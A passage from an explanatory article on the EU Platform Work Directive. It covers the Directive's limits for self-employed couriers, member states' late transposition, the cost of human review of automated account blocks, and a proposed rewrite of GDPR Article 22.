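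Ana's employment status still matters. Only employees' representatives have the full right to be consulted before a platform introduces or substantially changes its software. The safety rules also protect only employees. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, platforms may not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on employees or endangers their health. Tight delivery deadlines could break that rule, but a self-employed courier couldn't rely on it.

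The articles on explanation and review also exclude "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation on online marketplaces that broadly means people who sell goods or services to consumers through an intermediary as part of their trade. Courts may have to decide which self-employed workers this covers. A couriers' platform that sets the price and picks the customer may not count as an intermediary, but a site where freelancers negotiate their own contracts might count as one.

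The Directive does not cover warehouse workers or other employees outside platforms, even if similar software manages them. It bans searching a database to identify someone from their face, and still allows comparing a courier's selfie with the photo on file, as Uber Eats did with Pa Edrissa Manjang. But a human would have to make any decision to block him.

### After the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published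 a draft.

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country writes it into national law, so Ana would have these rights in Italy but couldn't yet demand most of them in Germany.

The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed, and that this costs public budgets up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions. Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to take prompt legal action against governments that miss the deadline. The process is slow, but it can lead to fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays in adopting a directive to protect whistle-blowers.

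### Cost, fraud and trade secrets

Platforms have reason to worry about the cost of human decisions. At ten minutes each, reviewing Foodinho's 53,861 automatic blocks in 2022 would have taken a person about 9,000 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. At an hour each, it would have taken about 30 full-time jobs. That seems affordable for a company with more than 36,000 couriers, though much of the time would have gone to confirming that documents had expired.

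The fraud objection, which Uber also raised in Amsterdam, is stronger. But the Directive requires platforms to disclose only the main factors and their relative importance, much as the Dutch appeal court did. The Directive also doesn't require 14 days' notice, so a human reviewer can suspend a suspected thief immediately.

Courts will be able to order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, including trade secrets, but they must protect it. This should prevent competitors from getting the information through a lawsuit. The protection is less reassuring for a company that has to describe its ranking system to thousands of couriers, some of whom also work for its rivals.

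Critics such as Veena Dubal doubt that information helps people who have no power to change their terms. One worker in the Indian study thought that workers wouldn't understand the "maths" behind the app even if companies explained it. The quick-commerce strikers in Delhi, who said their pay had been cut, got the company to raise payouts by refusing orders, without learning the pay formula.

The Directive partly addresses this criticism. Employees' representatives can choose an expert to examine a proposed change, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay the expert's reasonable costs. But the platform only has to consult the representatives, so it can still introduce the change if the expert advises against it.

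### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

The GDPR applies directly in every EU country, so Article 22 remains a blocked courier's main protection in the 23 countries that missed the deadline. The Court of Justice has interpreted the article as a ban with exceptions.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal, part of its Digital Omnibus package, would instead list the cases in which companies may make solely automated decisions. The three exceptions and the safeguards for workers would stay. But a company could claim that its contract requires an automated decision even if a human could have made it.

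Under the current text, a platform that relies on its contracts must explain why a person couldn't do the job. The new wording would largely remove that requirement. Uber, for example, could say that it needs to block suspicious accounts automatically to run its service, and drivers could no longer object that its staff could have checked the accounts first.

Negotiators may drop the change from the package. The Commission also wants to let companies refuse data access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse them for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might argue that collecting pay records for a lawsuit counts as abuse. This could harm worker audits more than the change to Article 22 would, because the Oxford study of Uber's pay depended on these requests.

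Once a country adopts the Directive, platforms there will need a human to block an account, regardless of any changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. The Directive requires platforms to explain automated decisions about pay and job assignment, but it doesn't require a human to make them. Employees outside platform work would have only the GDPR.
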